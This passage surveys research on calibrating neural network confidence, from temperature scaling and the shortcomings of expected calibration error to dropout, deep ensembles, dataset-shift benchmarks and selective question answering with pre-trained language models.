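At temperature T = 1, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67. At T = 2 the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, with exponentials of 2.72, 1.65 and 1, and the top probability falls to 2.72/5.37 = 0.51. Suppose the network gives these raw scores to 100 images and the top-scoring label is right for 51 of them. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 16 percentage points at T = 1 and matches it at T = 2.

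Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, because dividing the scores by a positive number and taking exponentials both keep them in order, so the predicted label stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro proved that among all methods that recalibrate by a linear transformation of the scores, temperature scaling is the only one guaranteed to preserve accuracy.

Fitting T makes a network's log loss on the labelled examples equal to the loss its own probabilities imply. An overconfident network starts with a higher loss than that. The method fails if the network makes no mistakes on the labelled examples, perhaps because there are too few examples. The best T is then zero, which makes the network completely certain of every prediction. One remedy is to forbid values below 1.

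Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to 1958, when the statistician David Cox fitted the same single parameter to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated.

More flexible methods did worse. Matrix scaling lets every raw score influence every other, which for CIFAR-100 means fitting 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images. It raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier for each label, but the multipliers were nearly equal, so it was nearly equivalent to temperature scaling. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the accuracy observed in its bin. It reduced ECE on most datasets, but it can change the predicted label, and on photographs of 200 bird species it raised the error rate from 23% to 55%.

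Temperature scaling can, however, change which of two inputs a network is more confident about. Suppose the network gives one image the scores 1, 0 and −10, and another the scores 1.8, 0 and 0. At T = 1 it is 73% confident about the first and 75% about the second. At T = 2 it is 62% and 55% confident, so the order reverses. This cannot happen with only two labels, because confidence then depends only on the difference between the two scores.

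The method is now part of scikit-learn, a standard software library, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still recommends it as the simplest and most effective way to recalibrate a trained classifier. The guide incorrectly states that Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in transformers, the design behind today's language models, which they did not test. Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled examples came from the same distribution as the test data, an assumption that Ovadia and colleagues later dropped.

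### Flaws in expected calibration error

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero without separating right answers from wrong ones. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs 50% for every picture in a collection that is half dogs and half cats.

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) measured a Vision Transformer's accuracy on 10,000 labelled ImageNet images, then reported that accuracy as the model's confidence in its prediction for each of 40,000 other images.

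| Confidence reported | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| After temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| The same number every time | 85.1% | 0.2% | 1.45 | 0.28 |

The constant has the best accuracy and ECE of the three, but the log loss and Brier score, which are proper scores, reveal its weakness. Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential papers relied mainly on accuracy and ECE, including that of Guo and colleagues, who put their log-loss results in an appendix. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) points out that a model can have a poor proper score and still be calibrated, so researchers who want to assess both overall predictive quality and calibration need a proper score and ECE.

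The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) shows this with 1,000 constructed predictions. A model gives 450 of them a confidence of 0.52 and is wrong every time. It gives the other 550 a confidence of 0.58 and is right every time. With ten bins, all 1,000 fall between 0.5 and 0.6. Their average confidence is 0.553 and their accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With the 15 bins that Guo and colleagues used, a boundary at 0.533 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42, or about 0.47.

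Kumar and colleagues proved that, given enough data, binning can hide calibration error but never add to it, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. They recalibrated an ImageNet classifier and measured the remaining error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. With 15 bins, this error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. ECE, which uses the average gap, showed the same pattern. They concluded that nobody can measure the true error of a temperature-scaled network from a finite sample, because its confidence can take any value and hardly any two predictions have the same confidence.

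With too many bins, each bin holds few predictions, and chance variation can look like miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model that makes ten predictions at 50% confidence will often get four or six right instead of five. The problem is worse for neural networks because most of their confidences are close to 100%, so one or two bins hold most of the predictions and the others are nearly empty.

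The form of ECE that Guo and colleagues used measures calibration only for the model's top answer. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The patient has good reason to care whether the 10% is accurate, but the calculation doesn't include it.

### The repairs of 2019

Nixon and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, proposed several changes to ECE. Static calibration error calculates ECE separately on the probabilities for each label and averages the results, so the 10% for the cancer would count. Adaptive calibration error also sets the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. A third variant ignores probabilities below a small threshold, such as 1%, because in a task with 1,000 labels nearly all probabilities are tiny and would outweigh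 the rest.

These choices changed how well recalibration methods scored. On ImageNet, histogram binning cut ECE from 6.7% to 1.5%, but when Nixon and colleagues calculated the error separately for each label, it fell only from 22.4% to 18.1%. They also ranked eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 with 32 versions of the measure. Temperature scaling came first under ordinary ECE and seventh under a version that used equally filled bins and treated each label separately. They recommended calculating the error separately for each label, with equally filled bins and squared gaps, but acknowledged that equally filled bins can become very wide where predictions are sparse.

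Kumar and colleagues instead changed the recalibration method so that its error could be measured. Their method fits a smooth curve, as temperature scaling does, then divides the curve's outputs into equally filled bins and replaces each output with the average for its bin. The model can then give only, say, 100 different confidence values, and a researcher can check the accuracy at each one. With 1,000 labelled examples from CIFAR-10, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning. Binning the outputs loses some detail, which can slightly worsen the Brier score.

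To deal with chance variation, they took a correction from meteorology. From the squared gap in each bin it subtracts

ô(1 − ô) / (n − 1)

where ô is the accuracy in the bin and n is the number of predictions there. For the ten predictions at 50%, chance alone produces an average squared gap of 0.025, and the correction also averages 0.025, so the two cancel. Kumar and colleagues proved that with this correction the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of in proportion to it.

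None of these replaced the original ECE. Chidambaram and Ge wrote in 2024 that it was almost certainly the most used calibration measure. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) still uses it for the top answer, alongside the Brier score and log loss. Researchers also applied it to language models.

Kumar and colleagues put dataset shift first in their list of open questions. If a model trained on handwritten digits has to read photographs of house numbers, an engineer with a few labelled photographs can recalibrate it, since this requires fitting only a handful of parameters. They did not know how to keep a model calibrated without labels from the new source.

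## 2016–2025: Ensembles and the test under dataset shift

Two existing methods partly answered the question Kumar and colleagues left open. Both collect several predictions for the same input and treat disagreement as a warning, which requires no labels. In 2019 a team at Google tested both, along with temperature scaling, on data that differed more and more from the training set.

### Monte Carlo dropout

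Dropout is a training technique that guards against overfitting. For each training example it switches off a random selection of the network's units, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and scale down the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. Train a network with dropout in the usual way.
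2. Run the same input through the network many times. Each pass switches off different units, so the outputs vary.
3. Average the outputs to get a prediction, and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

The method works on any network already trained with dropout. The passes can run in parallel, and about ten give a reasonable estimate.

Gal and Ghahramani argued that people often mistake a softmax output for the model's confidence. A network learns one function from its training data, and far from that data the function may produce extreme scores, which the softmax turns into a probability near 1. Many other functions would fit the training data equally well but give different scores there.

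Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated this with a digit classifier and 12 images of a 1, each rotated a little further than the last. The network classified the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the last five as a 7. For the images it classified as a 5, the softmax outputs varied very widely across 100 dropout passes, so a single pass could have shown high confidence in an answer that the next pass contradicted. They suggested that a system should ask a person to label such an image.

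In another test, networks learned from about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii and then had to extrapolate. Far beyond the end of the data, the ordinary network confidently predicted a senseless value. The average of the dropout passes was also wrong, but the passes varied widely. With one common type of unit in the network, this spread kept growing with distance from the data, and with another it levelled off.

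The theory behind the method is Bayesian. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights and predicts by averaging the predictions of all the weight settings that remain plausible given the data. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, so each pass is effectively a draw from the approximate distribution over weights.

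### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, took a more direct route, which was to train several networks. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Use a proper score as the training objective. Most classifiers already do, because the log loss is proper.
2. Optionally, add slightly altered copies of the training examples, each changed in the direction that most increases the network's loss. This makes the predictions smoother around the training data.
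3. Train several networks separately, five by default. All of them see the full training set, but each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order.
4. Average their probabilities.

Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a random resample of the training data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. Random starting weights and random ordering of the training data made the members different enough from one another.

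They tested ensembles of up to ten networks on ImageNet. Most of the improvement came from the first few.

| Networks | Error rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.79 |

They also tested whether a network "knows what it knows" by giving it inputs from classes that were not in its training data. When they showed letters to networks trained on digits, the ensemble's uncertainty rose as they added members, much faster than Monte Carlo dropout's did with more passes. Dropout remained highly confident about some letters. The ensemble members' predictions agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

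Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted the Bayesian reading of dropout because engineers often choose the dropout rate without reference to the training data, while any sensible distribution over the weights should depend on those data. They thought it more plausible to treat the dropout passes as an ensemble whose members share their weights. Predicting with ten dropout passes or ten separate networks takes ten times the computation of a single prediction, but the separate networks also take ten times the training and storage.

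### Splitting the entropy

Averaging hides some information. An average of 50/50 can come from members that all say 50/50 or from members that are certain of opposite answers. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, can separate the two cases:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has an entropy of 0. Let pₘ be the prediction of member m, M the number of members and p̄ their average. Then

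H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the members' individual uncertainty, and the rest is their disagreement. Here are three ensembles of four networks that classify a picture as a dog or a cat.

| Members' predictions | Total | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four say 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two are certain of dog, two of cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
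| Two say 90% dog, two say 90% cat | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

All three ensembles have a confidence of 50%. In the first row the uncertainty looks aleatoric, as with a fair coin. In the second it looks epistemic, because the training data did not determine the answer and the networks learned different ones. The disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the network's weights, or how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which weights are right. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement with a formula that equals this quantity multiplied by the number of networks in the ensemble. Other researchers later applied the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to ensembles of language models.

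An ensemble can miss some of the epistemic uncertainty because its members all learn from the same data. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured how much by giving the training examples random weights, which imitates collecting a somewhat different dataset, and training several networks on each reweighted version. This let them separate the disagreement caused by randomness in training from the disagreement caused by the choice of data. Randomness in training caused most of the disagreement, and an ordinary deep ensemble captures that part.

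Jain and Bates also proved that their full measure approaches the Bayesian measure as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the family of models includes the true model, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had noted is rarely the case in practice. Measures of disagreement also cannot reveal a mistake that all members of the ensemble share.

### The 2019 benchmark

Lakshminarayanan also wrote "Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (2019) with Ovadia and seven other researchers at Google and DeepMind. They cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on the need for robustness under shift, and argued that measuring uncertainty matters most under those conditions. Earlier work had tested ensembles on wholly unfamiliar inputs, but nobody had compared the main methods on a large scale as the data gradually shifted.

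They compared seven methods. The baseline was a plain network that used its highest softmax probability as its confidence. They also tested temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data, Monte Carlo dropout with up to 300 passes, and ensembles of ten networks. Stochastic variational inference, a more explicitly Bayesian method, learns an average and a spread for each weight, then draws many sets of weights and averages their predictions. The last two methods applied dropout and variational inference only to the network's last layer to reduce computation. They left out methods that need examples of unfamiliar inputs for training.

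The first test used handwritten digits that were rotated or shifted sideways. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all the methods, but their Brier scores differed. Variational inference was the least accurate on undistorted digits but had by far the best Brier score on heavily distorted ones. This ranking did not hold in the larger tests. Variational inference was hard to get working on ImageNet, and it performed so poorly on advertising data that the paper's charts omit it.

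Applying the 16 distortions at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets gave 80 distorted versions of each. Each group of figures in the table lists, in order, the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of the expected calibration error (ECE) across these versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10: ¼ | ½ | ¾ | ImageNet: ¼ | ½ | ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
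| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Variational inference | 2.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Where the distortion did little damage, dropout had a lower ECE than the ensemble on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while temperature scaling did so only on CIFAR-10. The ensemble's advantage was clearest in the worst cases, and it was also the most accurate method on distorted images. The extra parameters in its ten networks do not alone explain this, since doubling the number of filters in a single network improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high strengths of distortion. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did slightly better, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

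On ImageNet, dropout's median ECE was less than half the plain network's, but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. The median Brier score was 0.726 for temperature scaling and 0.667 for the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling, which is true of ECE on the photographs but not of the Brier score on ImageNet.

The text test used a small recurrent network that sorted newsgroup posts into ten topics with 95.5% accuracy. The researchers then gave it posts on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about posts on the new topics than about familiar ones. Temperature scaling hardly raised the network's uncertainty about the new topics. The two last-layer methods did worse than the plain network because they made more high-confidence mistakes.

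The advertising data had 37 million records, and the task was to predict whether somebody would click on an advertisement. To simulate shift, the researchers replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones. Temperature scaling worsened the median Brier score, from 0.385 for the plain network to 0.391. The ensemble had the best median, 0.366, but dropout overtook it once more than 60% of the entries were random. The ensemble's lead seems to have come mostly from the reliability term of the Brier score, which stayed better than that of the other methods over most of the range of shift, even though its resolution fell the fastest. The ensemble's median ECE, however, was slightly worse than the plain network's, at 10.0% against 9.7%.

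Every method still had difficulty with inputs that belonged to none of the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues hoped that a model's predictions on such inputs would indicate that it "knows what it does not know", but most classifiers trained on digits were highly confident when given letters. In another test, classifiers trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble again did best, but even its predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

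### Why temperature scaling failed as the shift grew

Temperature scaling corrects a network's overconfidence on the examples used to fit the temperature. Suppose a network chooses between two labels and, on every clean photograph, scores its preferred label 3 higher than the other. The softmax turns this gap into 95% confidence. If the network is right 88% of the time, a temperature of 1.5 corrects the overconfidence, because it reduces the gap to 3/1.5 = 2, which gives 88% confidence.

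When the camera fogs up, the gap shrinks to 2.4 and the network is right only 60% of the time. With the temperature still at 1.5, its confidence is 83%, which is 23 points too high. The right temperature for fogged photographs would be about 6, but finding it requires labelled photographs taken in fog. The fitted temperature still helps, because without it the confidence would have been 92%. In the photograph tests too, temperature scaling kept ECE lower than the plain network's, but it corrected confidence much less accurately under shift.

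For the same reason, good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of good calibration under shift. A temperature can remove nearly all of the calibration error on clean images, but it gives the network no information about fog. An ensemble adjusts its confidence separately for each input. If three networks each give a clean photograph 95% for "dog", their average is 95%. If fog leads two of them to give 90% to "dog" and the third to give 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the average for "dog" drops to 63%. This drop requires no labels, but it depends on the networks making different mistakes.

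Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, kept temperature scaling but changed the data used to fit it. They distorted labelled photographs at several strengths, so that the right answers were still known, and fitted a temperature for each strength. For a batch of new, unlabelled photographs, they used the temperature from the distorted set on which the network's average confidence was closest to its average on the new batch. In one example, the closest set gave the lowest calibration error even though its photographs were pixelated and the new ones were warped.

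A simpler version, which fits a single temperature to all the distorted sets together, worked about as well. Earlier methods weighted each labelled photograph by how common its kind was in the new data, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described, so they had to estimate new weights for every shift. Salvador and colleagues reported outperforming these methods on both artificial and natural shifts. Their approach still assumes that a network's average confidence indicates its accuracy, which fails if a new kind of image sharply lowers accuracy but leaves confidence high.

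### Newer networks under shift

Ovadia and colleagues tested convolutional networks on photographs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a later paper from a team at Google, reports tests of 180 image models from 16 families on 79 ImageNet-sized datasets. Calibration still worsened as distortion grew, but much more slowly for some newer families, such as Vision Transformers. The team thought that for these models the loss of accuracy was likely to matter more in practice than the loss of calibration.

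Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE on clean images but were better calibrated on heavily distorted ones, especially after temperature scaling. One network's ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.8% even when the number of pre-training images increased 300-fold.

The paper also qualifies the conclusion that calibration on familiar data does not predict calibration under shift. The models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet kept that position on three other test sets: newly collected photographs, drawings and sculptures of the same objects, and photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them. The two findings are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty on a fixed network design, while the later study compared designs. Calibration that comes from a network's design may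 carry over to new data better than calibration that comes from a correction fitted afterwards.

The Google team also compared two networks for a system that can abstain at a penalty, as in Chow's rule. One network was eight percentage points more accurate, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. For abstention rates up to 70%, the more accurate network had the lower penalty at every ratio of error to abstention penalties they tried. The team warned that even the direction of the relationship between accuracy and ECE could depend on the number of bins, because chance variation adds more to the measured ECE of less accurate models.

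Four years later, researchers in Frankfurt and Heidelberg found that the trend had changed again. *Beyond Overconfidence* compares three newer image models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with older ones, including a Vision Transformer. On clean ImageNet photographs, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the Vision Transformer.

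The newer models' ECE fell as the photographs became more distorted. On newly collected photographs, it fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The newer models were well calibrated under shift partly because they had started out underconfident, and shift, which usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, offset some of that underconfidence.

Temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence that had protected calibration under distortion. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 9.4% to 1.6%, but it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two highest strengths of distortion. The researchers also retrained some of the networks on four kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on these images. When the researchers distorted the skin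 images, calibration error again rose with the error rate, even in the newer designs. They concluded that the robustness seen on ImageNet probably came from training on vast numbers of similar pictures.

### Are ensembles better calibrated than their members?

The same offsetting of errors helps explain a dispute about ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, argued that averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence, which improves calibration only if the members are overconfident.

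Suppose two networks choose between two labels. Each always reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of every 68 cases, or 94%. An ensemble that averages their predictions still reports 80% confidence in those cases, so it is underconfident even though each network is perfectly calibrated.

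Rahaman and Thiery proved a general version of this for yes-or-no predictions. They define a quantity D, which is the Brier score minus the score that the model's own probabilities imply. D is positive for an overconfident model, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. With equal weights, their result amounts to

D(ensemble) = average D of the members − 2 × (average variance of the members' predictions).

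The variance is never negative, so averaging never raises D, and it lowers D more when the members differ more. In the example, D falls from 0 to about −0.06.

Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. Averaging the networks' predictions then made calibration worse. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with mixup and dropout had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9% individually, while their ensemble had an ECE of 9.1%. Rahaman and Thiery recommended averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the averaged predictions. In tests with little training data, such as 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, this could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble.

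Wu and Gales (2021) showed in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if an ensemble's members are calibrated and combining them improves accuracy, the ensemble cannot also be calibrated over the same groups of inputs. An ensemble's confidence in its answer can never exceed its members' average confidence in theirs. If the ensemble and its members were all calibrated over the same groups, each one's accuracy would equal its confidence, so the ensemble could not be more accurate than its average member. Wu and Gales advised calibrating the ensemble's final prediction instead of its members.

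Both papers are consistent with the 2019 results. Lowering confidence helps when networks are overconfident, and Ovadia and colleagues saw the largest benefit from ensembles under heavy shift, where their networks were most overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery also found that networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images became more overconfident as the test images became less like the training images. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 survey, still calls deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" but notes that their apparent advantage narrows once the members are properly calibrated.

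### Natural shifts

Most of this evidence came from artificially distorted photographs. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice. A network might be trained on mammograms from one scanner and tested on mammograms from another, or trained to recognise wild animals at some locations and tested on photographs from elsewhere. Other tasks involved chest X-rays from different hospitals and tissue samples stained by different procedures.

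Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, whichever calibration method the researchers combined them with. Under shift, it was better to calibrate each member before averaging, not after, as Rahaman and Thiery had recommended. The theory suggests this is because averaging calibrated members makes an ensemble underconfident on familiar data, and shift then raises its confidence relative to its accuracy. Calibrating after averaging removes that initial underconfidence. Roschewitz and colleagues found that improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data, which fits this explanation.

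For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task, such as pictures of textures, to the examples used for calibration. This worked with every calibration method tested but was not worth doing for ensembles. Recent methods designed for shift did not necessarily do better than simpler ones. Classifiers adapted from foundation models (large networks pre-trained on very broad data) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, and ensembles of these adapted classifiers gave the best results overall.

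## 2020–2022: Question-answering systems that abstain on unfamiliar data

The 2019 benchmark had used a small recurrent network for ordinary text. Language researchers were by then moving to pre-trained transformers such as Google's BERT, which first learns from a large body of text by filling in hidden words and then learns a task from labelled examples. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tested whether the confidence of such models remained reliable when the data changed, and whether a system could use it to decide when not to answer.

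### Pre-trained transformers as classifiers

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared BERT and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pre-trained version of it, with two smaller networks that lacked this pre-training. Each model learned three tasks:

- **Inference.** The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The new data came from other kinds of writing.
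- **Paraphrase.** It decides whether two sentences mean the same. The training pairs came from the question site Quora and the new pairs from Twitter.
- **Continuation.** It picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a sentence. The new examples exploit weaknesses of pre-trained models.

Desai and Durrett calculated expected calibration error (ECE) with Guo and colleagues' formula, using ten bins. The table compares RoBERTa (110 million parameters) with ESIM (4 million), the larger of the two other networks.

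| Task | Model | Accuracy: familiar data | New data | ECE: familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | ESIM | 88.3% | 60.9% | 1.3% | 12.8% |
| Inference | RoBERTa | 91.2% | 78.8% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Paraphrase | ESIM | 87.8% | 84.0% | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| Paraphrase | RoBERTa | 91.1% | 86.7% | 2.3% | 9.6% |
| Continuation | ESIM | 52.1% | 32.1% | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Continuation | RoBERTa | 82.5% | 41.7% | 1.8% | 11.9% |

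Guo and colleagues had found that larger networks were worse calibrated. RoBERTa is far larger than ESIM but had the lower ECE in four of the six comparisons. Its ECE still rose on all three new datasets.

Temperature scaling had the same limit as in the photograph tests. Fitted on familiar data, it brought RoBERTa's ECE below 1% on all three familiar test sets, but it lowered the error only from 11.9% to 11.2% on the new continuations. The fitted temperature was 1.10, and the best one for the new continuations would have been 2.77.

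Label smoothing did better there. It trains a network towards softer targets, for example 90% for the correct label and 5% for each of two others, instead of 100% and 0%. This cut RoBERTa's ECE on the new continuations to 2.1%, but raised it on familiar ones from 1.8% to 8.8%. The smoothed network is probably underconfident on familiar data, which keeps it better calibrated under shift, as with the newer image models.

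### The probability of an answer

The models in these tests were still classifiers with two to four options. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) treated language models as generators of text. It calculated the confidence in each candidate answer by dividing the probability of the whole answer by the total for all the candidates. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.03, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, the confidence in the first is 0.03/0.05, or 60%.

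Jiang and colleagues mainly tested T5, a language model from Google, and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on many question-answering datasets. They asked whether the models' probabilities were well calibrated, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave respiration a probability of almost 100% and photosynthesis almost none. The 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA had an accuracy of 77% and an ECE of 9.5% on one group of multiple-choice datasets, and 44% and 22.2% on a much harder set. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, because Jiang and colleagues put every candidate answer into the bins, not just the one the model chose.

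They then trained UnifiedQA further to widen the gap between correct and incorrect candidates, which reduced the ECE on the harder set to 14.4%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 7.5%. However, they had fitted the temperature on other datasets, and for the easier group it was 1.35, higher than the best value of 1.13. RoBERTa's fitted temperature had been too low for the new continuations. Without labels from the new data, an engineer cannot tell whether a temperature will be too high or too low.

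Larger models were better calibrated. The 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA had an ECE of 6.7% on the easier group. Jiang and colleagues noted that this contradicted the result for image classifiers, and suggested that language models have so much training data that extra capacity goes into modelling the text better. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) later reported that calibration improved with size in almost all of its tests.

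The probability also depended on wording. One question asked for a description of Addison, who had practised for months for a driving exam. The model gave the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04, but gave its synonym "dedicated" 0.94. Jiang and colleagues therefore paraphrased each candidate answer by translating it into German and back, and added up the paraphrases' probabilities. This reduced the ECE on the harder set from 14.4% to 12.2%. They left out questions with free-form answers because they had no good way to grade paraphrases of a correct answer, which are also correct.

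### Selective question answering

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied abstention directly. The work has documented ties to the earlier research. Percy Liang had co-written "Verified Uncertainty Calibration", and the paper cites Chow, El-Yaniv and Wiener, and the 2019 benchmark. Its experiment had four steps:

1. Train BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a phrase from the passage.
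2. Choose two of five other question-answering datasets. One is the "known" foreign dataset, from which the developer has a few examples. The other is "unknown" until the test.
3. Train a second, much simpler model, the calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer is right. Its training data are 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT has not trained on and 1,600 questions from the known dataset.
4. Test the combined system on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from the unknown dataset.

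They repeated this for all 20 ordered pairs of datasets and averaged the results. The calibrator is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses seven features: the length of the passage, the length of BERT's answer, and BERT's five highest softmax probabilities.

The table gives the share of questions each method can answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers correct.

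| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with BERT also trained on the known dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking, BERT trained on SQuAD only | 74.9% | 66.6% |

BERT correctly answered 81% of SQuAD questions but only 39% on average on the other datasets, which came to about 60% of the mixture. A perfect ranking would put all the correct answers first. The system could then add wrong answers until they made up a fifth of the total, giving a coverage of 59.9/0.8 = 74.9%.

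The calibrator closed about 30% of the gap between the softmax and this ceiling. On 8,000 questions, it answered about 630 more than the softmax did. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD reached 53.7%, so most of the gain did not require data from outside SQuAD. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes did slightly better than the full calibrator, at 57.5%, but took 30 times the computation. The two combined reached 60.0%.

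All these figures use the threshold that turned out to be right for the test questions. Unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, this one does not guarantee an error rate in advance.

Some of the errors may also not have been real mistakes. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident errors on one pair of datasets and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or slightly different stretches of text from the reference answer.

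### Why uneven overconfidence ruins the ranking

The risk–coverage curve depends only on how a system ranks its answers by confidence, so uniform overconfidence doesn't affect it. Overconfidence that differs between groups of questions can make it worse. At a softmax confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. Suppose it gives this confidence to 100 questions from each group. A threshold must either accept all 200 and get 62.5% right, or reject them all. A system that could tell the two groups apart would answer only the SQuAD questions and get 80% right.

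The calibrator had a large advantage over softmax only when the test mixed SQuAD questions with questions from other sources. The advantage almost disappeared when all the test questions came from SQuAD, and also when none did.

Kamath and colleagues also recorded which questions each system answered at 80% accuracy. Their figures imply that the softmax threshold accepted about 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the others, while the calibrator accepted about 76% and 36%. The calibrator's gain therefore came almost entirely from SQuAD questions. The softmax threshold had to be high enough to reject wrong answers to unfamiliar questions, so it also rejected many correct answers to familiar ones.

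Even with the calibrator, only 60% of the answers to unfamiliar questions were right, so someone who asked only such questions would see an error rate of 40%, compared with 20% overall.

The calibrator probably worked partly by recognising which dataset a question came from. Without passage length as an input, which varies greatly between datasets, its coverage fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. It also improved most when the known and unknown datasets were alike. Training it on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use snippets from the web, helped with the other. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

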